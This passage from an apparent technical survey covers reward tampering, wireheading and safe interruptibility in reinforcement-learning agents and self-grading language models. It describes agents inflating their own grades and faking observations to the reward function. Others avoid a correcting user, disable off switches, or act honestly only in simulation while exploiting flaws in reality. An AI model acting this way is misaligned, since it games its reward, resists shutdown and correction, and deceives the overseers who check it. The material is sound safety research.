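Critics of this argument reply that developers still have to give the agent the right goal. If they accidentally reward it for pictures of diamonds, it may come to care about pictures and pursue them just as hard. From the developers' point of view, it would again exploit the gap between what they wanted and what they specified. Supporters answer that evaluator-based agents have an additional problem, because they try to fool the evaluator even when training has worked as planned. Both sides rely mainly on thought experiments.

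There is better evidence that training can push a system to exploit its evaluator even without a planner. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that training a system to score well on a helper model's output makes it more likely to exploit that model. TD3 trains its actor to find actions its critic rates highly, so it needs a correction for overestimates even though the actor chooses its actions. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge that stayed at the top of a ladder had also learned to exploit a learned reward function without planning against it. However, a frozen policy no longer searches for actions that exploit the evaluator's mistakes once training ends, while a planner searches again in every new situation.

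### Limiting the search and penalizing uncertainty

A developer can also keep the planner but restrict its search to actions the learned policy recommends. Hamrick and colleagues provide some support for this approach, having found that MuZero's performance fell sharply when its search ignored the policy's recommendations. But they measured only game scores, and a poorly trained policy can recommend bad actions.

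One way to limit a search is to take plans from a trusted source and choose at random among the best-rated 1%. If one plan in 100,000 from that source misleads the evaluator, the chance of choosing such a plan is at most 0.00001 / 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. In the example with normal errors, the chosen plan has an average true value of 1.9, compared with 3.4 for the best-rated of a million. The guarantee depends on how rarely the trusted source produces misleading plans. The risk also adds up over repeated choices. At 1 in 1,000 per choice, an agent that makes 1,000 choices has a 63% chance of choosing at least one misleading plan. A softer version, often called regularized search, lowers a plan's score more when the trusted source was less likely to propose it.

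An uncertainty penalty instead lowers the score of plans whose value is hard to estimate. In the eleven-action example, subtracting two standard deviations from each uncertain estimate raises the chance of picking the good action from 18% to 99%. But the agent will often pass over an uncertain action that really is better.

The calculation also requires an accurate estimate of how large the agent's errors are. KataGo's near-certainty in lost positions suggests that a network's own confidence is not a reliable guide. Disagreement between several evaluators may be a better measure of uncertainty, but they can all make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues' attacker, trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, a separate superhuman program.

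## How to tell whether an agent will tamper with its reward

KataGo's attackers won by finding positions that its value function misjudged, without changing the function, whereas a wireheading agent interferes with the reward itself. To predict whether an agent will do this, an inspector needs to know whether tampering would increase its reward, how the agent chooses its actions, and whether it is likely to discover that it can tamper.

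### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies idealized agents that can learn any computable environment and plan perfectly in it. Each agent has a delusion box between its sensors and the world. With every action, the agent can send the box a program that alters its observations.

An agent that maximizes reward will use the box, because its reward is part of what it observes. It can program the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box being real, and r̄ its average reward without the box. Trying the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent would get perfect reward in every world that has no box. So the agent uses the box once

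$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that normally earns 0.5 per step needs to be 67% sure that the box works, and one that earns 0.9 needs to be 91% sure. Either agent can become that sure by experimenting.

Other goals have the same problem if they depend only on observations. An agent that wants to see a certain result can display the result sooner than it can bring it about. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly can show itself something predictable. Ring and Orseau found only one exception among the four types they considered, an agent that seeks knowledge. It wants observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and it learns nothing from a display that it programmed itself. (They offer these results as arguments and not as full proofs.)

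They also consider a simplified case in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In this case, the ideal reward-maximizer acts exactly like an agent that aims only to survive, because it keeps its perfect reward only while its code stays intact.

### Goals about the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes an agent that learns a model of the world from its observations, then scores the state of the world according to that model. The agent's observations are only evidence about the state it scores, so faking them doesn't help the agent.

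In one of Hibbard's examples, the world consists of three on-off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except for a 1% chance at each step that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables and earns a point whenever it guesses the third correctly. It can also overwrite what it sees. Hibbard proves that it won't, because the hidden variable always equals the previous value of a visible one, so an agent that keeps looking is right every time. If it overwrote what it sees, its best guess would be right about 83% of the time after 35 missed readings and 66% after 100.

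The proof covers this example, not model-based agents in general. Hibbard points out that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model wouldn't need to keep observing it. The designer must also describe the target well enough for the agent to find it in a model it hasn't learned yet. "The variable you can't see" is easy to find among three variables, but "John Smith's health" would be much harder to find in a model like MuZero's, whose internal states needn't correspond to anything a person would recognize.

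The agent's model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies to this concern that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, because the two need different remedies.

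Suppose cell 1 of the corridor has a button that rewrites the reward function so that every later step gives a reward of 1. An agent in cell 1 that judges plans by the reward it will observe expects 0.9 from walking to the goal. It presses the button instead, because it expects no reward for the press but then 1 per step forever if it stays in the corridor, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + … = 9.

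The remedy is current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent scores every predicted future with the reward function it has now. If R_t is the function in force at step t, the agent replaces the first of these sums with the second:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t R_t(s_t,a_t) \qquad \longrightarrow \qquad \sum_t \gamma^t R_{\text{now}}(s_t,a_t)$$

Under the current function, a step inside the corridor is worth nothing whether or not the agent has pressed the button, so pressing it only wastes a step.

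The return the agent expects from pressing the button depends on what it assumes about its later behaviour. If it plans as though it will always follow its current reward function, it expects to press the button and then walk to the goal, for a return of 0.81. If it accounts for the fact that it will follow the new function after the press, it expects to stay in the corridor forever, for a return of 0 under its current function. Everitt and colleagues call the first agent TI-ignoring and the second TI-considering, where TI stands for time inconsistency.

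The TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents both leave the button alone, but they respond differently to a correction. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent's route passes a user who will correct the mistake, and the grid also has switches that set the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reward-maximizer uses the switches to make both valuable and collects both. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and the switches so it can keep collecting rocks. The TI-ignoring agent leaves the switches alone, walks past the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

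These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not later versions of itself. For the TI-considering agent, the function must also carry no useful information about the world. Otherwise the agent might change it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

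### Deceiving the reward function

An agent that optimizes its current reward function may still give it false observations. In another of the paper's grid worlds, the reward function counts the diamonds the agent sees in the goal area. The agent can earn reward without changing the function by taping small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

In the corridor, suppose the reward function pays 1 whenever the camera shows the goal, and the agent can hold up a photograph of it. Each plan then has the following value from cell 1:

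| How the agent judges plans | Walk to the goal | Press the button | Hold up the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward it will observe | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| Current function, applied to camera images | 0.9 | 0 or 0.81 | 10 |
| Current function, applied to believed position | 0.9 | 0 or 0.81 | 0 |

Hibbard proposed applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues point out that the reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly. In one world model, the numbers (0.9, 0.1) might mean that the agent is probably in cell 1, and in another that it is probably in cell 2. If training changes the world model but not the reward function, the agent may start to pursue the opposite of what it pursued before. A TI-considering agent might therefore resist changes to its world model as well.

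A planner with a readable world model has an advantage here because its designers can define reward in terms of the planner's beliefs. DQN and PPO have no separate world model for the reward function to use. But the analysis covers only what an agent would gain if it maximized the stated objective, and a trained network might pursue something else.

### Does a trained policy seek reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained policies mostly won't seek reward. He builds on Mikulik's point that reward changes a policy only after the policy has acted.

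Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the AI to do that, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. Later the AI may understand that the button controls its training, but it still has no obvious motive to press the button. Doing so would even work against the AI's goal, since it would train the AI to press buttons instead of clearing up trash.

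Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training doesn't necessarily produce agents that want high reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as the red door did in Mikulik's maze.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to policy-gradient methods without a world model, such as PPO and REINFORCE. The essay contrasts them with value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, its value would spread back from state to state until the agent set off to get it. Turner thinks this is mostly irrelevant to real agents, because they don't explore everything, and an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

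Critics object that the argument overlooks systems like AlphaZero, which search for moves with high predicted value and so seem to optimize their predicted reward. They also doubt that a policy must tamper during training to learn to seek reward. Suppose the person with the reward button sometimes presses it when the AI has only hidden trash under a rug. An AI that does whatever gets the button pressed would then receive more reward than one that only tries to clear up. Ordinary grading mistakes could therefore train an AI to seek reward, and it might tamper at its first good opportunity.

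This seems like the best objection to applying the essay to very capable agents. It requires a policy that can already reason about its training, so it has little force for a small network in a maze. Turner does expect generally intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, but not as their main goal.

### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Byrnes similarly distinguishes between weak and strong wireheading drives in model-based agents. The drive is weak if the desire for reward is one among many, and strong if it outweighs all the others.

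Even a weak drive can dominate an agent's behaviour if the agent can satisfy it endlessly, so a small difference in the drive's strength can change the behaviour a lot. Suppose the corridor agent wants the goal but also gets d points of satisfaction from each press of the button. Pressing once and then walking to the goal is worth d + 0.81, compared with 0.9 for walking straight there. If d is below 0.09, the agent never presses. If d is above 0.09, each further press is also worth the delay, so the agent presses forever.

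An agent might avoid tampering with its reward because it understands that tampering would change its motives. Hibbard gives the same reason for not trying methamphetamine, since addiction would replace a person's current concern for health and family. But an agent can refuse for this reason only if it can predict how its motives would change and judges that change by the motives it has now.

### Never finding the exploit, or refusing it

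An agent that never tampers during a test may have no idea that it can. The arguments above make different predictions depending on what the agent has experienced:

| Agent | Before it has ever tampered | After it tampers during training and gets more reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The Q-value of tampering is a guess, and exploration will eventually test it | The Q-value rises, and the agent picks the action if it ranks highest |
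| Policy gradient | No update directly rewards tampering | Tampering becomes more likely |
| Planner that predicts observed reward | May find the exploit in its world model without trying it | Tampers if the predicted return is highest |
| Planner that uses its current reward function | May find the exploit, but gains nothing by changing the function | Still refuses to change the function, but may deceive its inputs |

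The last row applies only while training doesn't change the planner's reward function. If a learned reward model is trained on the tampered rewards, it will learn to predict them, and the planner will start choosing actions to obtain them.

Suppose the corridor's policy-gradient agent has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button each time it visits cell 1. Over 100,000 visits, the chance that it presses at least once is about 10%. If it presses once and then walks to the goal as usual, it receives 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 instead of 0.9, so the update makes pressing more likely. The absence of earlier presses showed only that the agent hadn't found the exploit.

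An inspector can test whether an agent will tamper with its reward by running a copy of it. The inspector can first check the training log for past tampering. If there is none, the agent may not have learned what tampering does, so the inspector can force the copy to tamper a few times with learning switched on and see whether it continues. If the agent is a planner, the inspector can also check whether its world model correctly predicts the effect of tampering, since its refusal to tamper is informative only if that prediction is correct.

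Another test is to increase how much an agent must give up to tamper. The stronger its drive to tamper, the more it should give up before it stops. But an agent may also keep tampering because it never learned anything better to do.

### PPO agents that could reset their needs

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested PPO in DoorKey, a small puzzle in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Solving the puzzle quickly pays almost 1. The agent also has three needs, to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need h starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount at every step. The agent earns extra reward for reducing its total drive D:

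$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2, \qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

In half of the main comparison, the agent had an action that reset all its needs to zero. Taking this action tampers with the reward function's inputs but leaves its formula unchanged.

The reset can't earn unlimited reward. When we add up the extra rewards without discounting, all the terms in the middle cancel:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0 = 0.75$$

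The starting drive D is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't fall below zero, so the agent can gain at most 0.75 in net reward, which it collects by pressing at once. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step, after ten steps D has risen to 3 × (10/160)² ≈ 0.012. The agent loses 0.012 in reward during those steps, and a second press only regains it. Discounting doesn't raise the cap, because the loss comes before the gain and so counts for slightly more.

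An agent that never solves the puzzle can therefore earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a way to press once or twice, solve the puzzle and earn at least 1.46. An ideal reward-maximizer would tamper a little and still finish the task, but the PPO agents did much worse:

| Growth of needs per step | Advantages rescaled in each batch | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
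|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, 2 of 80 training runs solved DoorKey with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second puzzle, KeyCorridor, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the reset and 20 of 20 succeeded without it.

The agents' policies stayed close to random and didn't fixate on the reset button, which they pressed on 6–27% of steps, compared with 14% for random choice. They usually picked up the key but rarely opened the door. They collected 93–96% of the 0.75 reward available from their needs, but less than half of what they could have collected by also solving the puzzle. This is a failure to learn. It isn't good evidence that the agents wanted reward, because an agent that wanted reward would have gone to the goal.

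Metoyer suggests an explanation but didn't test it. A near-random agent presses often enough to keep its needs low, so it gets most of the 0.75 without learning anything. The frequent small rewards for pressing may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Most of these agents reached the goal by chance early in training, but of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before they declined. Turner allows for something similar, writing that an AI which hits the reward button while exploring will become more likely to hit it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the AI understands what the button does.

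### What a price per press changes

Metoyer then charged the agent for each press, with needs growing by 1/160 per step and advantages rescaled:

| Price per press | Runs that solved DoorKey | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

A penalty of 0.1 may be enough to deter an agent that can collect 0.75 with its first press, because an agent that solves the puzzle picks up the key and opens the door anyway, which relieves most of its needs without a press. In a smaller version of the puzzle, tampering was worth only about 0.012 more than solving without it, and an ideal agent stopped pressing once the penalty passed 0.0114.

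The PPO agents' behavior changed at a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, which fits that calculation. Before the experiment, Metoyer had predicted the opposite, that only about 3 of 20 runs would solve the puzzle at a penalty of 0.1. Seven of the 20 runs still pressed at least once per episode at that penalty, but they also solved the puzzle.

A developer who can list the ways to tamper can test for it by increasing the penalty for each one in a copy of the environment and checking whether performance on the task recovers. In a real system, it would be harder to penalize tampering that nobody has noticed, and an agent might tamper with the penalty too.

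Without a reset, some PPO agents repeatedly dropped and picked up the key. This exploits the reward formula without tampering with it. At a growth rate of 1/30, 18 of 20 runs in DoorKey ended up doing this, even though solving the puzzle earned more. The behavior didn't persist in KeyCorridor, so it seems to depend on the task.

### Letting the agent veto its own training

Metoyer's agents learned from every reward they received. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether an agent could use what it already values to reject suspicious experience. They wrapped their method around DDQN (another name for Double DQN) and TD3. Alongside its Q-function, the agent has a learned reward model. The wrapper works in four steps:

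1. The agent acts and receives a reward. If the reward is close to what its reward model predicted, the agent stores the experience and trains as usual.
2. If not, the wrapper makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates. One copy learns only from the stored experience, and the other also learns from the new experience.
3. The wrapper runs both copies in a model of the environment and scores their behaviour with the agent's present reward model and Q-function.
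4. The agent keeps the new experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. Otherwise, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

The score is the predicted reward over n steps plus the discounted Q-value at the end:

$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n, a_n)$$

Suppose the corridor agent has just pressed the button for the first time, and its reward model still predicts 0 for every step except entering the goal. The copy that learns from the press will press the button and then bump into the wall forever. Over 30 steps, that copy scores 0.03 and the other scores 0.9, so the agent discards the press.

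If n were 1, the tampering copy would score 0.73, because its Q-value after the press is still based on the agent going to the goal later, which this copy won't do. Opryshko and colleagues had a similar problem in early trials, when short predictions sometimes favoured an exploiting policy that stayed still over one that had to cross low-reward states first. A value function alone can therefore make tampering look almost harmless, because it doesn't account for how the agent will behave afterwards.

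### What the veto guarantees

Let J be a policy's true return under the reward the designers intended, and Ĵ the agent's own score for it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε for the policies it compares. If the agent accepts an experience, the copy that learned from it (marked +) must have scored at least as well as the other (marked 0). This gives

$$J(\pi_+) \ge \hat J(\pi_+) - \varepsilon \ge \hat J(\pi_0) - \varepsilon \ge J(\pi_0) - 2\varepsilon$$

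So an accepted experience can make the forecast policy worse by at most 2ε. By the same reasoning, the agent never rejects an experience that would improve the forecast policy by more than 2ε. These bounds apply to each decision separately, so many small losses could still add up.

If the wrapper predicts the environment perfectly, ε depends on the largest error in the reward model, ε_R, and the largest error in the Q-function, ε_Q:

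$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q$$

With γ = 0.95 and n = 30, as in most of the grid worlds, ε is at most about 15.7 times the reward model's error plus 0.21 times the Q-function's error. If those errors are 0.01 and 1, ε is at most 0.37. A longer prediction puts more weight on the reward model and less on the Q-function, which should help when the Q-function is inaccurate for unfamiliar behaviour, as it often is.

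### How well the veto worked

Opryshko and colleagues tried the wrapper in four grid worlds and on three simulated robots. In one grid world, the agent should move a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points and keeps the agent moving the box down. In another, a switch makes worthless rocks give 10 points each. One robot, an arm, gets 50 points for holding its tip in a hidden spot for 15 steps.

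Ordinary DDQN and TD3 learned to exploit the false rewards. In all seven cases, with the wrapper, they did about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward. On the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

Much of this success may come from the reward model rather than the veto. When the researchers removed the veto and trained the agent on a frozen copy of its early reward model, it did as well as an agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The veto helped most clearly in a grid world with a punishment cell where the agent loses points only while a supervisor is present. The frozen reward model was inaccurate there, and the agent's true performance collapsed without the veto.

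The agent also needs clean data at the start. For the grid worlds, the researchers first trained it in versions without the exploit. For the robots, random movements were enough because they almost never triggered the false reward. In the box-moving task, 300 steps of this early training were enough in every run, but the wrapper gave no protection without any early training. An agent whose reward model has already learned to value the exploit will accept more of it.

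The veto also depends on when the agent makes the comparison. It failed when each comparison covered only a single update, because one update barely changes the policy. By the time the policy does change, the reward model and Q-function have also started to assign high value to the exploit.

The wrapper couldn't protect an agent whose world model treated false observations as real. In the fourth grid world, the agent should water tomatoes, but standing on a bucket makes all the tomatoes look watered. The veto worked only when the researchers gave the wrapper a model that tracked the tomatoes' real state. This is the photograph problem again, since a reward model can't detect the tampering if its input shows only watered tomatoes. In most of the other tasks, the wrapper predicted outcomes using the true environment. A learned model worked in the box-moving task, but that environment is easy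 to predict.

These agents encounter the exploit, but the wrapper stops them from learning it. That is different from having a policy that recognizes tampering and avoids it. If a developer removed the wrapper and left learning on, the agent would probably learn to tamper as the ordinary versions did.

### Language models that grade themselves

A language model that grades its own answers can tamper simply by giving itself high grades, if those grades become its reward. Africa and Ting (2026) tested this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* with two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were simple arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarizing news articles in one sentence.

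Each model was trained with REINFORCE under three conditions. In the control condition, an external measure of quality set the reward. In the honest condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade didn't affect its reward. In the self-grade condition, the model's grade of itself was its reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, but the summaries' quality score stayed near 0.05. Under external grading, both were about 0.20. The gap between grades and quality was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make tampering more attractive because honest work earns reward less reliably.

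Tampering accounts for only part of the gap between summary grades and quality scores. Even in the honest condition, the grades were about 0.55 higher than the quality scores because the models were overconfident. Without that baseline, one might attribute the whole gap to the reward.

Tampering is provably the best choice if it always gives a reward of 1 and honest work gives at most a smaller amount, r_task. An agent that works honestly for one step loses at least 1 − r_task compared with tampering, whatever the discount factor, because it can always tamper afterwards. For example, if honest work earns at most 0.8, the agent loses at least 0.2 with each honest step.

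The proof concerns an optimal agent, and the experiment doesn't show that the models reasoned like one. They had to produce a grade every time, so they were almost certain to find the exploit, and REINFORCE made high grades more likely each time one earned a reward. The reward didn't depend on the answer's quality, so it didn't directly train the models to write better summaries. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its reward and keep doing the task.

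Taking the grade out of the reward removed most of the incentive to inflate grades in these experiments. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it realized that the grades affect whether people trust or release it.

### What these experiments compare

Value-based and policy-based agents both exploited false or self-controlled rewards in these experiments. DDQN, which has no separate policy, learned to collect false rewards, and the language models, which were trained without a critic, learned to inflate their grades. TD3, which has both an actor and a critic, also exploited the false rewards. So an agent can learn to exploit such rewards whether or not it has a value function.

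The experiments don't show which kind of agent tampers more readily. Metoyer tested only PPO, Opryshko and colleagues only DDQN and TD3, and Africa and Ting only REINFORCE, all with different tasks and exploits. Metoyer also cites earlier work on value-based agents, including Q-learning agents that became "addicted" to a drug-like reward in the game Snake and a deep Q-network that exploited a cheap sensor, but the exploits in that work were different too.

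A fair comparison would give each agent the same task, the same exploit and the same amount of experience with it. DDQN's random exploration and stored experience might lead it to an exploit that PPO misses, much as stored experience helped DQN in the maze with the ice. The comparison should also include a planner that uses its current reward function, both with an accurate world model and with a deceived one. The theory makes its clearest prediction about such a planner, but none of these three experiments tested one. The wrapper comes closest. It uses the agent's current values to choose what to learn, but the agent still picks its actions with an ordinary Q-function or actor.

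## How training methods respond when an agent is overridden

An agent that loses reward whenever someone stops it may learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. The robot loses the reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though nobody meant the shutdowns as feedback on its work.

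Deleting interrupted episodes from the training data can bias an agent toward the behavior that gets interrupted. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which an agent chooses between two routes worth 1/2 and 1/3 on average, ignoring discounting. A supervisor interrupts the agent whenever the second route turns out badly. If the developer deletes those episodes, only the good outcomes of the second route remain, so it appears to be worth 2/3 and the agent switches to it.

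Orseau and Armstrong instead let the supervisor replace the agent's action, so the learning algorithm processes a stop as if the agent had chosen it. They call an agent safely interruptible if, after many such overrides, it still learns the policy that would be best if nobody overrode it again. Safe interruptibility differs from obedience. As *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, a developer can build overrides into any policy, but doing so may change what the agent learns.

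### Q-learning and Sarsa at an off switch

Suppose a robot starts one step from a doorway, and the goal is one step beyond the doorway. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Half the time, when the robot is in the doorway, a supervisor uses an off switch to replace its action "forward" with "stop", which ends the episode without reward. The robot can also spend one step at the start pressing a button that disables the off switch.

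Without overrides, going straight is worth 0.9 to the robot and pressing the button first is worth 0.81. With overrides, going straight is worth only 0.45. We want the robot to go straight without pressing the button.

When the supervisor stops a robot trained with Q-learning, the executed action is "stop", so the update lowers the Q-value of "stop" towards 0. The Q-value of "forward" changes only when the robot actually goes forward, so it settles at 1. The target for going straight uses the higher of these two Q-values, which gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot does not press the button.

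Sarsa is a close relative of Q-learning that replaces the highest next Q-value with the Q-value of the action a′ that the agent executes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

In the doorway, a′ is "forward" half the time and "stop" the other half. Going straight is therefore worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45, and the robot learns to press the button. If the supervisor intervened with probability p, Sarsa's value for going straight would be 0.9(1 − p), so the robot would learn to press the button once p exceeded 0.1.

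Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given enough exploration, and that Sarsa isn't. They repair Sarsa by drawing a′, the next action used in its update, from the agent's own policy, even when the supervisor forces a different action. The robot's own next action would be "forward", so the repaired Sarsa goes straight too.

Q-learning is indifferent to being overridden only if the software records the action the robot actually took. If the software recorded "forward" each time the supervisor stopped the robot, the Q-value of "forward" would average 0.5, and a robot trained with Q-learning would also press the button.

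The indifference also makes the Q-values harder to interpret. Q-learning predicts 0.9 for going straight, but the robot averages 0.45. An inspector who compared the two might suspect maximization bias, even though the prediction is correct for a world without overrides.

### Gridworld tests

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested how neural network agents respond to being interrupted. In its off-switch environment, an agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. To get there, it must cross a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer route over a button.

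"AI Safety Gridworlds" trained A2C, an actor-critic method, and Rainbow, an extension of DQN, for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button that disabled interruptions, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions. Rainbow needed a small code change so that it learned from the executed action rather than the one it had proposed.

A second environment tests the opposite ability. A flask of whisky gives the agent 5 points, but drinking it makes the agent act at random 90% of the time, so it takes much longer to reach a gold coin worth 50 points. Rainbow drank the whisky, but learned to walk around it when trained with Sarsa's update.

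Leike and colleagues had switched off Rainbow's usual multi-step returns, in which the target adds up several actual rewards before using a Q-value. With three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The doorway example shows why. A two-step target for going straight includes the reward the robot gets in the doorway, which averages 0.5, so going straight is worth 0.45 again. A value-based agent with multi-step returns may therefore learn to avoid overrides, even though a textbook would classify it as Q-learning.

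### Three objectives that come apart

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether a training method is off-policy doesn't determine how it responds when the agent is overridden. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to this property. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about the best policy while following another one, and Sarsa is on-policy.

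They extend the usual mathematical description of an environment, a Markov decision process, with a rule P_A for overrides. Given the agent's policy π, the rule determines the probability of executing each action:

$$\dot\pi(a|s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

They call π the virtual policy, π̇ the empirical policy, and the extended description a modified-action Markov decision process. P_A can depend on all of π, so it also covers a supervisor who reacts to what the agent would do in another situation.

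Without overrides, the common training objectives all lead to an optimal policy. With overrides they can lead to different ones. Evolution strategies try out many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, so they look for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\dot\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The rewards come from executed actions, so this objective takes every effect of the overrides into account. Q-learning looks for a solution of the Bellman equation:

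$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Sarsa averages over the next action instead of taking the highest value:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Langlois and Everitt call the method Virtual Sarsa if a′ comes from π and Empirical Sarsa if it comes from π̇. Virtual Sarsa corresponds to Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version.

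In Q-learning, P_A doesn't appear in the Bellman equation, so overrides don't change the equation or its only solution. Each update also has the right target on average, because the reward and the next state depend on which action the agent executed, not on who chose it. Overrides change only how often the agent tries each action, so its Q-values provably converge to those of the environment without overrides if it still tries every action in every state often enough.

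Virtual Sarsa eventually learns the same policy as Q-learning. Once exploration has faded, the agent's own next action is the one with the highest Q-value, so averaging over that action gives the same result as taking the maximum, as Q-learning does. Since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy, the on-policy/off-policy distinction doesn't predict how a method responds to overrides.

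Empirical Sarsa falls in between. Its Q-values account for overrides at later steps, but it picks the current action as if nobody will override it. It may avoid places where a supervisor intervenes, but it has no incentive to disguise its policy so that the supervisor lets an action through. Direct reward maximization gives an agent an incentive to do both.

### Behaving well only in simulation

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment to separate these cases. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task properly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If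 the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real one abort, which gives a reward of −3.

Every one of 100 training runs per method gave the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment:

| Method | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
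| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning never stops attempting to exploit the flaw, because it attributes each loss to "abort", the action that was executed, rather than to the action it selected. Empirical Sarsa favors the simulation because its value estimates for reality account for having to abort there. The evolution strategy needed far more training data, but it found a policy that appears honest in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

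Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are the preferable agents here, even though they earn the least reward, because the supervisor catches them constantly, which makes the flaw in the reward function obvious. That seems right as long as the supervisor catches them before they do any harm.

### What indifference costs

The four methods also divided cleanly on slightly modified versions of the two gridworlds:

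| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No method handled both supervision and damage correctly, because an agent that ignores a supervisor's changes to its actions also ignores changes caused by its own damage. Suppose nobody supervises the doorway, but crossing the threshold jams the robot's wheels half the time, and the software records each jam as "stop". The numbers are the same as in the supervised case, so a robot trained with Q-learning keeps going straight and earns an average of 0.45, when a detour would earn 0.81.

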